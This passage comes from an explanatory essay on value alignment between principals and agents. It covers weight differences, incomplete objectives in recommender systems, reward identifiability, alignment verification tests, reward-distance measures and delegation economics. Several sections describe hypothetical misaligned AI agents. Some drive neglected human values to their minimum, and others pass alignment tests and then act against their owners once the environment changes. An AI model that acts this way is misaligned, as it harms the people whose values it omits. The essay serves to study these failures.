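| 1 and 0 | 80% | 95% | almost 100% |

When the trade-off between the two attributes is gentle, an agent with equal weights gets at least 91.7% of the best value possible under the principal's weights, whatever those weights are. When the trade-off is sharp, the agent gets only 88.7% even if the principal's weights are 0.4 and 0.6. That principal would choose an option scoring 0.99 on the more important attribute and 0.02 on the other, but the agent chooses one scoring 0.53 on both.

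The table also shows that ignoring an attribute can be harmless or the worst mistake available, depending on the trade-off. When the trade-off is sharp, the principal would have given up nearly all of the second attribute anyway, so an agent who ignores it does no harm. When the trade-off is gentle, that agent gives up a great deal of the second attribute to gain very little of the first. A principal who faces sharp trade-offs should therefore check that the agent agrees about which attribute matters more, while one who faces gentle trade-offs should check that the agent doesn't neglect any attribute.

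McClelland concludes that accurate weights matter most for moderate trade-offs like the circular arc. Even there, the agent's weights can differ a lot from the principal's with little loss if they put the attributes in the right order of importance. When the principal's weight on an attribute is 0.25, an agent with any weight between 0.1 and 0.4 still gets the principal at least 95% of the value.

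The maximum gets narrower as the frontier gets straighter. When both parties weight the two values nearly equally, the loss is about $\theta^2/(2(a-1))$, which at $a=1.1$ is ten times the loss on the circle. This formula is accurate only for very small angles. At $a=1$ the frontier is a straight line, so the maximum is no longer flat, and the agent's choice jumps from one end of the line to the other as its weight passes one half.

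### Many options and few

On a smooth arc of options, any change in the direction of the weights changes the choice. With only a few options, the choice often stays the same, but the principal loses more when it does change. Suppose the agent's weights are 5° from the principal's, and the principal's are equally likely to point in any direction along the quarter circle. If the principal's favourite option on the full arc is worth 100 points, the average losses are as follows.

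| Options available | How often the choices differ | Average loss when they differ | Average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole arc | Always | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Seven, spaced 15° apart | 1 time in 3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Only the two ends | 1 time in 18 | 6.2 | 0.3 |

The average loss hardly changes with the number of options. With many options, the principal loses a little every time, while with few, the principal usually loses nothing but occasionally loses a lot. A principal who delegates hundreds of small decisions may not care which happens, but one who delegates a single important decision should. Winterfeldt and Edwards likewise apply their argument in full only where the options are numerous and closely spaced.

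The donor's loss jumps when an officer switches projects, because the two projects are then nearly tied under the officer's weights but not under the donor's. In the example with projects A, B and C, the donor puts a weight of 0.7 on health and values A at 6.9. Once the officer's weight on health falls below 0.571, the officer switches from A to B, which is worth 6 to the donor, a loss of 13%. Below 0.429, the officer picks C, which is worth 4.1 to the donor, 41% less than A.

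There is still a limit on how large a jump can be. Let $w$ and $u$ be the principal's and the agent's weights, $x$ the scores of the principal's best option, and $y$ the scores of the option the agent picks. Then

$$\text{value loss}=\sum_j w_j(x_j-y_j)\ \le\ \sum_j (w_j-u_j)(x_j-y_j).$$

This holds because the agent likes $y$ at least as much as $x$, so $\sum_j u_j(x_j-y_j)$ is zero or negative, and subtracting it can't make the total smaller. For the donor and an officer with a weight of 0.55, the limit is $0.15\times3+0.15\times4=1.05$, and the actual loss is 0.9. The inequality holds for any option set, so if both parties score the options in the same way, a small difference in weights can cause a large loss only when the options' scores are very far apart.

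### Small differences under strong optimisation

This limit seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's (2009) well-known argument in *Value is Fragile* that a future shaped by a very powerful AI would be almost worthless if the AI's goals lacked even one important human value. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might repeat a single ideal experience forever. Yudkowsky compared this to getting nine digits of a ten-digit phone number right, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

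A more powerful search alone doesn't produce this result. If an agent can now reach an arc with ten times the radius, the principal keeps the same share of a total ten times larger.

The result is similar when the agent searches through random options whose scores follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. The principal's weight vector has one component along the agent's vector and another at right angles to it. The agent's search finds options that score well in the first direction but are, on average, no better than typical in the second. The principal's average gain over a typical option is therefore $\cos\theta$ times the gain from a search with the principal's own weights, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. For example, a principal with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets 93% of the possible gain from an agent with equal weights, whether the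 agent searches a hundred options or a million.

A stronger search can make the donor worse off when the attributes compete. Suppose health and education have a correlation of −0.8 across the options, the donor's weight on health is only 0.25, and the officer cares only about health. The cosine, adjusted for the correlation as in the previous section, is then −0.61. For the donor, the best of 100 options by the officer's weights will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations worse than a typical option, and the best of 10,000 about 2.4 worse. But the difference in weights here is very large. An officer with a weight on health below about 0.61 would still do the donor some good.

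In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study agents that ignore an attribute completely. In their model, a human gives a robot an objective that covers only some of the attributes the human cares about. The attributes share a limited resource, so once it runs out, raising one means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world to score higher on its objective until it can do no better.

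Their first theorem is that if the world reaches a steady state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in its objective.

How bad this is depends on how low the neglected attributes can fall. In one of their examples, the designer of a website that recommends content values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and a system maximises only revenue and engagement, lowering the other two equally to do so. The total first rises to 20, the highest possible, when all four scores reach 5. It then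 falls. If scores cannot go below zero, it ends at 14.1, less than at the start, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at zero. The cosine rule gives the same result, because weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0 are at an angle of 45° to four equal weights, so the designer keeps 71% of the best total.

Under the condition in Theorem 2, the robot ends up at or below any given level of value, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with the shared resource, are roughly enough to ensure this. If the condition fails, the guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete objective. An unlimited loss thus requires a shared resource, an attribute with no weight in the agent's objective,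 and room for that attribute to fall without limit.

A small weight can have a very different effect from a weight of zero. Suppose an agent divides a resource between two goods, the value of each good is the logarithm of the amount spent on it, and the principal weights the two equally. An agent with a weight of $\varepsilon$ on the second good spends a share $\varepsilon$ of the resource on it. For the principal, this is as good as dividing a share $2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$ of the resource evenly between the two goods.

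| Agent's weight on the second good | Equivalent share of the resource, evenly divided |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 20% |
| 0 | 0% |

If an agent with a weight of 0.01 obtains a hundred times as much of the resource, the principal is as well off as if about 20 times the original amount had been divided evenly. An agent with a weight of zero leaves the principal with none of the second good, however much of the resource it obtains.

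Grace (2022) replied to Yudkowsky along these lines in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case*. The boredom example removes a whole part of human value, so it implies little about smaller errors. A face with no nose looks badly wrong, but systems trained on pictures of faces almost never produce one. So whether the fragility argument applies to a real system depends partly on whether its training tends to leave values out or to give them slightly wrong weights.

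Errors in how the agent values additional units of a good also matter. A small weight protects the second good in the logarithmic example only because the agent, like the principal, has diminishing returns. Suppose instead that the agent values each additional unit of a good equally and has weights of 0.51 and 0.49. It will spend everything on the first good, and the principal will do as badly as if the agent's second weight were zero. Comparing the two parties' weights would not reveal this. The limit on value loss doesn't apply, because it assumes that both parties score the options in the same way. This is probably the strongest argument for fragility that doesn't rely on a missing value.

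Carlsmith (2024), in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, applied the argument to people. If strong enough optimisation turns any small difference in values into a disaster, then other people's values should be dangerous too, because no two people have quite the same ones. This could be a reason to doubt the argument, or a reason not to give anyone that much power.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also look for ways to make an incomplete objective safe. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, any improvement by its own objective is also an improvement for the human. This is hard because there may be many such attributes, and the human may not be able to list them.

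The human can also update the objective as the world changes. If the robot wastes nothing, the human can tell it to pursue whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resource, and change the list when others overtake them. Every step is then an improvement, as long as the robot doesn't change the world faster than the human can respond. For the website, this means rewarding revenue and engagement at first and stopping when all four scores reach 5. The total is then at its maximum of 20, and would fall to 14.1 under the same objective if nobody intervened. Updating doesn't help if the robot may destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere. In that case, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

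## Sequences of decisions and tests of an agent's values

Many agents make a series of decisions, each affecting the options they have next. A robot that turns left at a junction will face different choices from one that turns right. Its owner therefore needs to know how it would act in every situation it might reach, but can usually watch it in only a few.

### Policies as options

Computer scientists usually model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step, the world is in one of a set of states, and the agent's action leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to each state or move, and a policy is a rule for what to do in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, each step of delay takes 10% off a reward's value.

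Suppose a robot stands on an island, with one cell of water between it and its goal. It can swim across, walk round over three cells of land, or wait where it is, which counts as another step on land. It stops when it reaches the goal. Its owner gives weights of 50 to reaching the goal, −1 to each step on land and −50 to each step in water. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, walking round takes $1+0.9+0.81=2.71$ discounted steps on land, and the goal's weight is multiplied by $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

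| Plan | Goal | Land | Water | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round | 0.73 | 2.71 | 0 | 33.7 |
| Swim | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Each plan is an option whose attributes are these discounted totals, and its value is a weighted sum as before. But a small weight can matter more here than in a single choice, because the robot may collect the reward at every step. If the robot's own weight on land were 6 instead of −1, waiting would have a value of 60 and walking to the goal 52.7, so the robot would never reach the goal.

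### Rewards that are consistent with a policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. At each state, compare the policy's action with every alternative, assuming that the agent goes back to the policy after that one step. If no single departure improves the total, no longer series of departures does either. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison gives a condition

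$$w\cdot\bigl(\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)\bigr)\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $a$ is the policy's action in state $s$, $b$ is an alternative, and $\Phi$ lists the discounted feature totals that follow from each. As in a single choice, each condition has a flat boundary.

On the island, all the comparisons for the policy of walking to the goal reduce to two conditions:

$$w_G-10\,w_L\ \ge\ 0,\qquad -0.171\,w_G+2.71\,w_L-w_W\ \ge\ 0.$$

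The condition on the left rules out waiting, and the one on the right rules out swimming. With weights of 50 on the goal and −1 on land, the robot walks round as long as its weight on water is below −11.3. The owner's weight on water is −50, more than four times that size, but it leads to the same route.

The weights that satisfy every condition form the policy's consistent reward set. Membership in this set is too weak a test of an agent's values, because some weights in it make other policies optimal too. A robot that gives everything a weight of zero satisfies both conditions, because zero is not less than zero. Every policy is optimal for that robot, so it might swim, walk or wait. A robot whose weight on water is exactly at the boundary is equally willing to swim and to walk round, so it might swim.

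### A test that excludes ties

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (*Value Alignment Verification*, 2021) set out to design a short "driver's test" to show whether a robot's values lead it to act as a person wants. They define the aligned reward set as all the reward functions under which every optimal policy is also optimal for the person. The all-zero reward is in this set only if the person is also indifferent to everything.

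To build the test, take each state, each action $a$ that is best for the person there and each action $b$ that is worse. Write the difference in their discounted feature totals as one row of a matrix $\Delta$. A robot with weights $w'$ passes if

$$\Delta w'>0$$

in every row. Many rows repeat the same condition or follow from others, and the tester can remove these. On the island, two rows remain.

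| Robot's weights (goal, land, water) | $w_G-10w_L$ | $-0.171w_G+2.71w_L-w_W$ | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, −1, −50 (same as the owner) | 60 | 38.7 | Walks round |
| 50, −1, −12 | 60 | 0.7 | Walks round |
| 50, −1, −10 | 60 | −1.3 | Swims |
| 50, 6, −50 | −10 | 57.7 | Waits for ever |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Could do anything |

Every robot that passes the test is aligned, but some harmless robots fail it. Suppose the owner likes two land routes equally and prefers both to swimming. The robot always takes the first route but would rather swim than take the second. It never does anything the owner would mind, yet it fails the row of the test that compares swimming with the second route.

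Brown and colleagues also allow a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, and count a policy as aligned if its value loss is at most $\varepsilon$ from every starting state. The robot that waits forever loses its owner 43.7 points from the original starting point and 60 from the cell next to the goal, so it counts as aligned only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 60.

Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment without further assumptions, because a robot that acts at random may happen to choose well every time. They therefore assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it only takes actions that are best under some fixed reward function. They also assume that this reward is a weighted sum of the same features that the person uses. These assumptions allow a few answers to predict behaviour in untested states.

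The tester can then ask for the robot's weights directly, ask how much reward it assigns to a few states, or ask which of two routes it prefers. In the paper's island example, which uses the same three weights as the owner's above, two preference questions are enough. One checks that the robot would rather finish at the goal than visit more land, and the other checks that it would rather cross land than water.

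For robots that can only show what they would do in a given state, Brown and colleagues tried less demanding approximate tests. Questioning the robot wherever a mistake would lose a lot of reward produced many redundant questions, and their number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward became no more complex. Questioning it only at the states behind the essential rows took two questions on the island, but in other grids this method sometimes passed a misaligned robot.

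### Tests built from people's preferences

Few people could write down their weights for driving, so Brown and colleagues used an algorithm that estimates weights from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They ran it in a driving simulator, where a simulated person with a hidden reward function made the comparisons. The algorithm then dropped redundant comparisons and those where the estimated difference in value was below $\varepsilon$. The remaining comparisons became the test.

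The best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions that the simulated person had answered. More answers improved accuracy, but gains were small beyond 50. However, the researchers counted a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on a much longer list of comparisons. The results therefore show that a short questionnaire can predict the answers to a long one, but not that it can predict how a car will drive.

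A pilot with real human preferences reached at most 72% accuracy. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, since the researchers had aimed for roughly equal numbers of aligned and misaligned candidates. They supplied the preferences themselves, and decided which candidates were truly aligned by checking whether one optimal trajectory looked reasonable. They acknowledge that this check doesn't show what a car would do in situations that sensible driving rarely leads to. The pilot is weak evidence that such tests work for real people.

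### Passing in one environment and failing in another

The robot with weights of 50, −1 and −12 passes the test on the original island. If the detour were five cells long instead of three, the robot would swim, because it would walk round only with a weight on water below −19.6. The owner would still want it to walk, and would lose 30.4 points.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler case. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, until A becomes unavailable. It then goes to C, the user's last choice. Watching it reach A any number of times would not have revealed the problem.

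More data from the same environment may not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies what remains unknown even with unlimited data. A reward is partially identifiable if several reward functions fit everything one could observe. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. The action is worth 5 on average whether the reward is 10 for X and 0 for Y or 0 for X and 10 for Y, so a policy learned from either reward function would be the same. If X becomes 90% likely after deployment, the action is worth 9 under the first reward function and 1 under the second.

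Their Theorem 4.2 generalises this example. Wherever the probabilities differ between the two environments, a reward function that fits the old one perfectly can give an action any average value in the new one. The theorem assumes that the reward for a move can depend on where the move leads. It applies to many kinds of data, including demonstrations by an optimal agent. Data from several environments can narrow the possibilities.

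People's mistakes can also help identify their reward. If someone is more likely to choose wrongly when two trajectories are close in value, how often they err indicates how large the difference is. Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, such answers identify the reward more fully than error-free answers, which reveal only how the trajectories rank.

An observer can also go wrong by assuming the wrong discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that standard ways of inferring rewards from behaviour are highly sensitive to even small errors in it. On the island, a robot that walks to the goal must have a weight on land no greater than a tenth of its weight on the goal if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and no greater than a hundredth if $\gamma$ is 0.99. A robot with weights of 50 on the goal and 1 on land would therefore walk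 to the goal under the lower discount factor and wait for ever under the higher one.

If the principal can list the environments in advance, the tester can combine the rows for all of them into one test. Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to cover every environment with the same states and rewards. The tester first rescales its rewards so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. In both test environments, the agent can either stay in its current state forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the worst.

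For a state worth 0.6 to the tester, $\alpha$ might be 0.55 in one environment, where the agent should stay, and 0.65 in the other, where it should gamble. An agent that does both must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65 once its rewards are rescaled. If it chooses correctly in both environments for every state, its rescaled rewards are all within 0.05 of the tester's. Over time, these errors add up to at most $0.05/(1-\gamma)$ for any policy. The agent may overvalue its own policy by this amount and undervalue the best policy by the same amount, so the value loss is at most twice this amount. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, that is 1 out of a highest possible total of 10. In general, a margin of $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ keeps the loss within $\varepsilon$.

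The theorem makes strong assumptions. The tester must know the right reward for every state and be able to change how the world works, and the agent must be perfectly rational. Each of the two queries also reveals the agent's entire policy. With 1,000 states, the test involves 1,996 separate choices. The margin shrinks as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, so a test designed for a low $\gamma$ doesn't give the same guarantee for a high one.

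### Changes in reward that make no difference

Some differences between reward functions are harmless in every environment. Positive scaling is one of them, as it is for weights in a single choice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can also add a particular kind of bonus. Give each state any number $\phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

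$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping, which engineers use to help a system learn faster. Suppose the cell next to the goal has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the robot gains 9 on entering that cell and loses 10 on leaving it one step later, which is a loss of 9 when discounted to the time of entry. If it waits there instead, it loses 1 at every step, and those losses also add up to 9 after discounting. Over any endless path, the discounted bonuses add up to minus the potential of the starting state, so the total doesn't depend on the policy.

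An ordinary bonus, by contrast, can change which decisions are best. If the owner adds 7 points for every step on land to keep the robot dry, its weight on land becomes 6 and it waits forever. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to preserve the best decisions without further assumptions about the environment.

The size of the difference between two sets of rewards is therefore a poor guide to how differently they make an agent behave. Shaping can change rewards greatly without changing the best policy, but multiplying a reward function by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two sets of tiny, almost equal rewards that lead to opposite behaviour.

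### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores harmless changes, which they call EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first puts each reward function into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a random state, action and next state. Any potential added to $s$ or $s'$ cancels out. The next step is to choose a spread of possible moves, called the coverage distribution, and calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over those moves. The distance is

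$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for opposite ones. Since a correlation is the cosine of an angle, the distance equals $\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two reward functions in their standard forms.

EPIC can detect differences that don't yet affect behaviour. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions for a small grid that have the same best policy when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes it worth taking a lower-reward route to stay away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, equivalent to an angle of about 31°.

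A small distance also limits the value loss, which this literature calls regret. If the principal has reward function $R$, the loss from following the agent's optimal policy is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $K$ is larger when the coverage distribution neglects moves that the two parties' best policies would make. This is a loose limit. If all of the principal's rewards have the same absolute size, it rules nothing out unless the distance is below one eighth, even when $K$ has its lowest possible value of 1.

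Poor coverage caused the clearest failure in their experiments. An agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Agents trained on two learned reward functions, at distances of about 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one, did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, even after the researchers moved the wall. Agents trained on two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, did much worse. The researchers also designed a reward function called Mirage, which was correct everywhere except near one remote spot, where the reward was higher than at the real goal. Its distance was only 0.017 when measured on moves by a randomly acting agent, because such an agent rarely went near that spot. But an agent trained on Mirage did as badly as the worst of the others. The distance rose to 0.40 when measured on moves from both random and expert agents.

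Researchers disagree about whether to include impossible moves when comparing reward functions. EPIC includes them because they might be possible in other environments. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object that a learned reward function can give meaningless values for moves unlike those in its training data. Their distance, DARD, uses information about how the environment works to focus on more realistic moves.

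Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further in tying the distance to one environment. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances ignore scaling, shaping and any change that leaves the average reward of each action the same, such as swapping the rewards for X and Y when both are equally likely. If the agent prefers policy $\pi_2$ to $\pi_1$, the principal's loss from the switch satisfies

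$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\ \le\ U\,\bigl(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\bigr)\,d,$$

where $J$ is the principal's expected total, $d$ is the distance and $U$ is a constant for that environment. There is also a matching lower limit. For some pair of policies, the switch that the agent prefers costs the principal at least a fixed multiple of $d$. EPIC has no such lower limit, and its upper limit can be uninformative when the rewards are large but all policies earn nearly the same total. Any distance with both of STARC's guarantees must agree with it up to constant factors.

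An agent can be at a positive STARC distance from its user and still choose well. The distance is zero only when the two rank all policies the same way, which is stricter than sharing a best policy. The agent that wrongly prefers C to B is at a positive distance from its user but loses nothing while A is available.

In simulations with 49,152 pairs of reward functions, one version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with the value loss from optimal policies, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimates in larger environments can be poor, though. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped version of it, when the true distance was zero. The estimate for the opposite reward function was 1.71, so the distances were in the right order, but their sizes were unreliable.

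Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, address the shortage of data behind many such errors. A grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 possible moves from one cell to another, but a robot that can only step to a neighbouring cell makes fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD can be very inaccurate when most moves are missing from the data, while STARC requires more computation. Their distance, SRRD, changes how EPIC removes shaping so that missing moves cause less error. In tests ranging from simple grids to the game StarCraft II, SRRD was better at recognising which reward functions came from the same agent.

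*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also from 2025, describes a distinct kind of problem, in which the learner must learn a reward now for use in an environment it will see only later. Better estimates of distance don't solve this problem, because they still need something to compare the learned reward with. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends reward distances particularly for data sets that contain the true rewards, since researchers can then check a learned reward without training an agent. Gleave and colleagues concede that the true reward is rarely available outside such data sets. They suggest comparing reward functions learned by different methods and putting more trust in those that agree, though methods that share a mistake would also agree.

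## How much difference a principal should accept

In the last three sections, the agent mostly differed from the principal only in its weights, so the best possible agent was one who shared the principal's weights. But principals usually delegate because the agent knows something they don't. A patient who doesn't know the right dose of a painkiller will probably do better with a doctor who does, even if the doctor cares a little more about pain and a little less about drowsiness than the patient does. How large a difference in weights the patient should accept depends on how much the doctor's knowledge is worth.

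### From weights to bias

Economists who study this problem usually work with bias, the distance between the decision the agent likes best and the one the principal likes best. Weights convert easily into bias when there are two objectives, each with its own ideal decision. Suppose a dose of $x_1$ is ideal for relieving pain, a dose of $x_2$ is ideal for staying alert, and the harm on each attribute grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. A patient who gives pain relief a weight of $w$ and alertness a weight of $1-w$ wants the dose $y$ that minimises

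$$w(y-x_1)^2+(1-w)(y-x_2)^2.$$

That dose is the weighted average $w x_1+(1-w)x_2$. A doctor whose weight on pain relief is $u$ prefers $u x_1+(1-u)x_2$, so the doctor's bias is

$$b=(u-w)(x_1-x_2),$$

the gap in weights times the distance between the two targets. If 120 mg is best for pain and 80 mg for alertness, a patient with equal weights wants 100 mg and a doctor with a weight of 0.6 on pain relief wants 104 mg. Moving the dose a distance $b$ from the patient's favourite raises the patient's total harm by exactly $b^2$, so the value loss here is 16.

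If the two targets coincide, the weights make no difference. If they are far apart, even a small gap in weights matters.

The doctor's bias is the same for every patient only if both targets shift by the same amount from one patient to the next, for instance because some people need 30 mg more of the drug for any effect. If only the pain target varies, the bias varies too. Most of the results below assume a constant bias.

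### What the agent's knowledge is worth

Suppose the patient's ideal dose is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 mg, and only the doctor can find out what it is. Economists call the unknown fact the state and usually rescale its range to run from 0 to 1, so a bias of 4 mg becomes $b=0.04$. With squared losses, this is the standard test case in the literature on delegation, which *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces to Holmström (1977).

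A principal who decides without any information does best to choose the middle of the range, and the average loss is the variance of the state, 1/12. A principal who lets the agent choose freely gets a decision that is always off by $b$, and loses $b^2$. Delegation is therefore better when

$$b<\sqrt{1/12}\approx 0.289.$$

In the original units, the patient who guesses 100 mg has an average loss of 833, compared with only 16 under the doctor with a weight of 0.6. Even a doctor who cared only about pain relief would have a bias of just 20 mg, and the patient's loss would be 400.

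The limit on bias can be converted into a limit on weights once the distance between the targets is known. If the state varies over a range $R$ and the targets are $D$ apart, letting the agent choose freely is better than making an uninformed decision as long as the gap in weights is below $0.289\,R/D$. With targets 40 mg apart, the limit is 0.72, which no doctor can exceed when the patient's weights are equal, because the gap is then at most 0.5. With targets 80 mg apart, the limit is 0.36, and a doctor who ignored alertness would do worse than an uninformed decision.

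Delegation can benefit the principal even when the agent's information is imperfect. With squared losses and a constant bias $b$, it does so whenever $b^2$ is smaller than the variance the agent's information removes, whatever the distribution of the state. If a test removes only half the variance, the largest acceptable bias falls from 0.289 to 0.204.

Uncertainty about the bias also raises the principal's expected loss from giving the agent free choice. If the principal doesn't know $b$, that loss is the average of $b^2$, which equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. An agent whose bias averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.3 is worse for the principal than no agent.

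### Limiting the agent's choices

In the standard case with $b$ up to one half, the principal does best by letting the agent choose any decision up to a cap of $1-b$. An agent with a bias of 0.2 makes its favourite decision when the state is below 0.6 and chooses the cap of 0.8 when the state is higher. States between 0.6 and 1 average 0.8, so the cap is what the principal would choose knowing only that the state was above 0.6. Ball and Gao show that the same condition determines the best cap for many other distributions of the state and for biases that vary with the state.

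The average loss under this rule is

$$b^2-\tfrac43 b^3,$$

which stays below 1/12 until $b$ reaches one half. A cap therefore raises the largest acceptable bias from 0.289 to 0.5. For the doctor who cares only about pain, the best cap is 130 mg, and it reduces the patient's average loss from 400 to 293.

Banning a middle range of decisions would not help here, because agents who preferred a decision in that range would move up as often as down. The ban would add errors without reducing the average bias. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that randomising doesn't help either. The principal could pull the agent's low decisions down a little by making higher ones riskier, but that risk would spread to every higher state and harm the principal more than the lower decisions helped.

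A cap suits many situations beyond the standard case. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) found in *Optimal delegation* that the best set of permitted decisions is a single interval when the two parties' preferences are aligned enough. A cap can also be best when the principal doesn't know the agent's bias. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a principal who dislikes large errors strongly enough should set one cap for all agents instead of offering them different terms.

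When the state can take only a few values, a small bias may not change the agent's decisions. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, give the example of a jury that might compromise by convicting on a lesser charge when the evidence on a serious one is unclear. The judge prevents this by telling jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. In their model the possible states are evenly spaced. If there are eleven, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the principal can permit only those eleven decisions. Any agent with a bias below 0.05 then always chooses the principal's favourite decision, because it is the permitted decision closest to the agent's own favourite. As the number of states grows, the best set of permitted decisions approaches the one in the standard case.

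Many choices are between separate options instead of points on a scale. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) considers a health service that values a treatment's efficacy minus its cost, and a doctor who values efficacy but also earns a share of the cost. Because they weight cost differently, the doctor is biased toward each treatment in proportion to its price, so the health service can control the doctor with a price limit. If the treatments' values are independent, the best price limit achieves at least a third of the value of the best list of permitted treatments. This guarantee is for the worst case, so the limit should usually do better, but the guarantee fails if the doctor also has an alternative of uncertain value that the service can't forbid.

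Restricting the agent's options can't always make delegation work well. In another of their examples, each of $n$ options has a 1 in $n$ chance of being worth almost 1 and is otherwise worthless, and the agent's biases are so large that it always picks the permitted option it is most biased towards. With ten options, any list of permitted options gives the principal about 0.1 on average. A perfectly aligned agent with the same information would achieve about 0.65.

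### Asking for advice instead

A principal could also keep the decision and ask the agent what the state is. But a biased agent has a reason to exaggerate, and the principal knows it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium the agent in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state.

With a bias of 0.1 in the standard case, the most informative report shows only whether the state is above or below 0.3. The principal responds with 0.15 to a low report and 0.65 to a high one. An agent who sees a state of exactly 0.3 would like a decision of 0.4, halfway between those two responses, so it has no reason to move the boundary. With finer reports, the agent would be tempted to claim a higher interval than the true one. The principal loses 0.031 on average, about three times as much as if it let the agent decide.

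The table gives the average loss from each arrangement as a percentage of the loss from an uninformed decision.

| Bias | One round of advice | Free choice by the agent | Choice up to the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 3% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 48% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 108% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 192% | 90% |

One round of advice conveys nothing once the agent's bias reaches 0.25. Letting the agent choose freely still beats an uninformed decision up to a bias of 0.289, so in this case delegation is better whenever such advice would be of any use. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows more generally that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with that agent, as long as the conflict between them isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping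 a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

Better forms of communication narrow the gap only slightly. A neutral mediator can add noise to the agent's report before passing it on, which weakens the link between the report and the decision and so makes exaggeration less tempting. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no such scheme can reduce the principal's average loss below $b(1-b)/3$. With a bias of 0.1, this limit is 0.030, compared with 0.031 without a mediator. Letting the agent choose freely does better than any mediator when $b$ is below one quarter, and letting it choose up to the best cap does better whenever $b$ is below one half.

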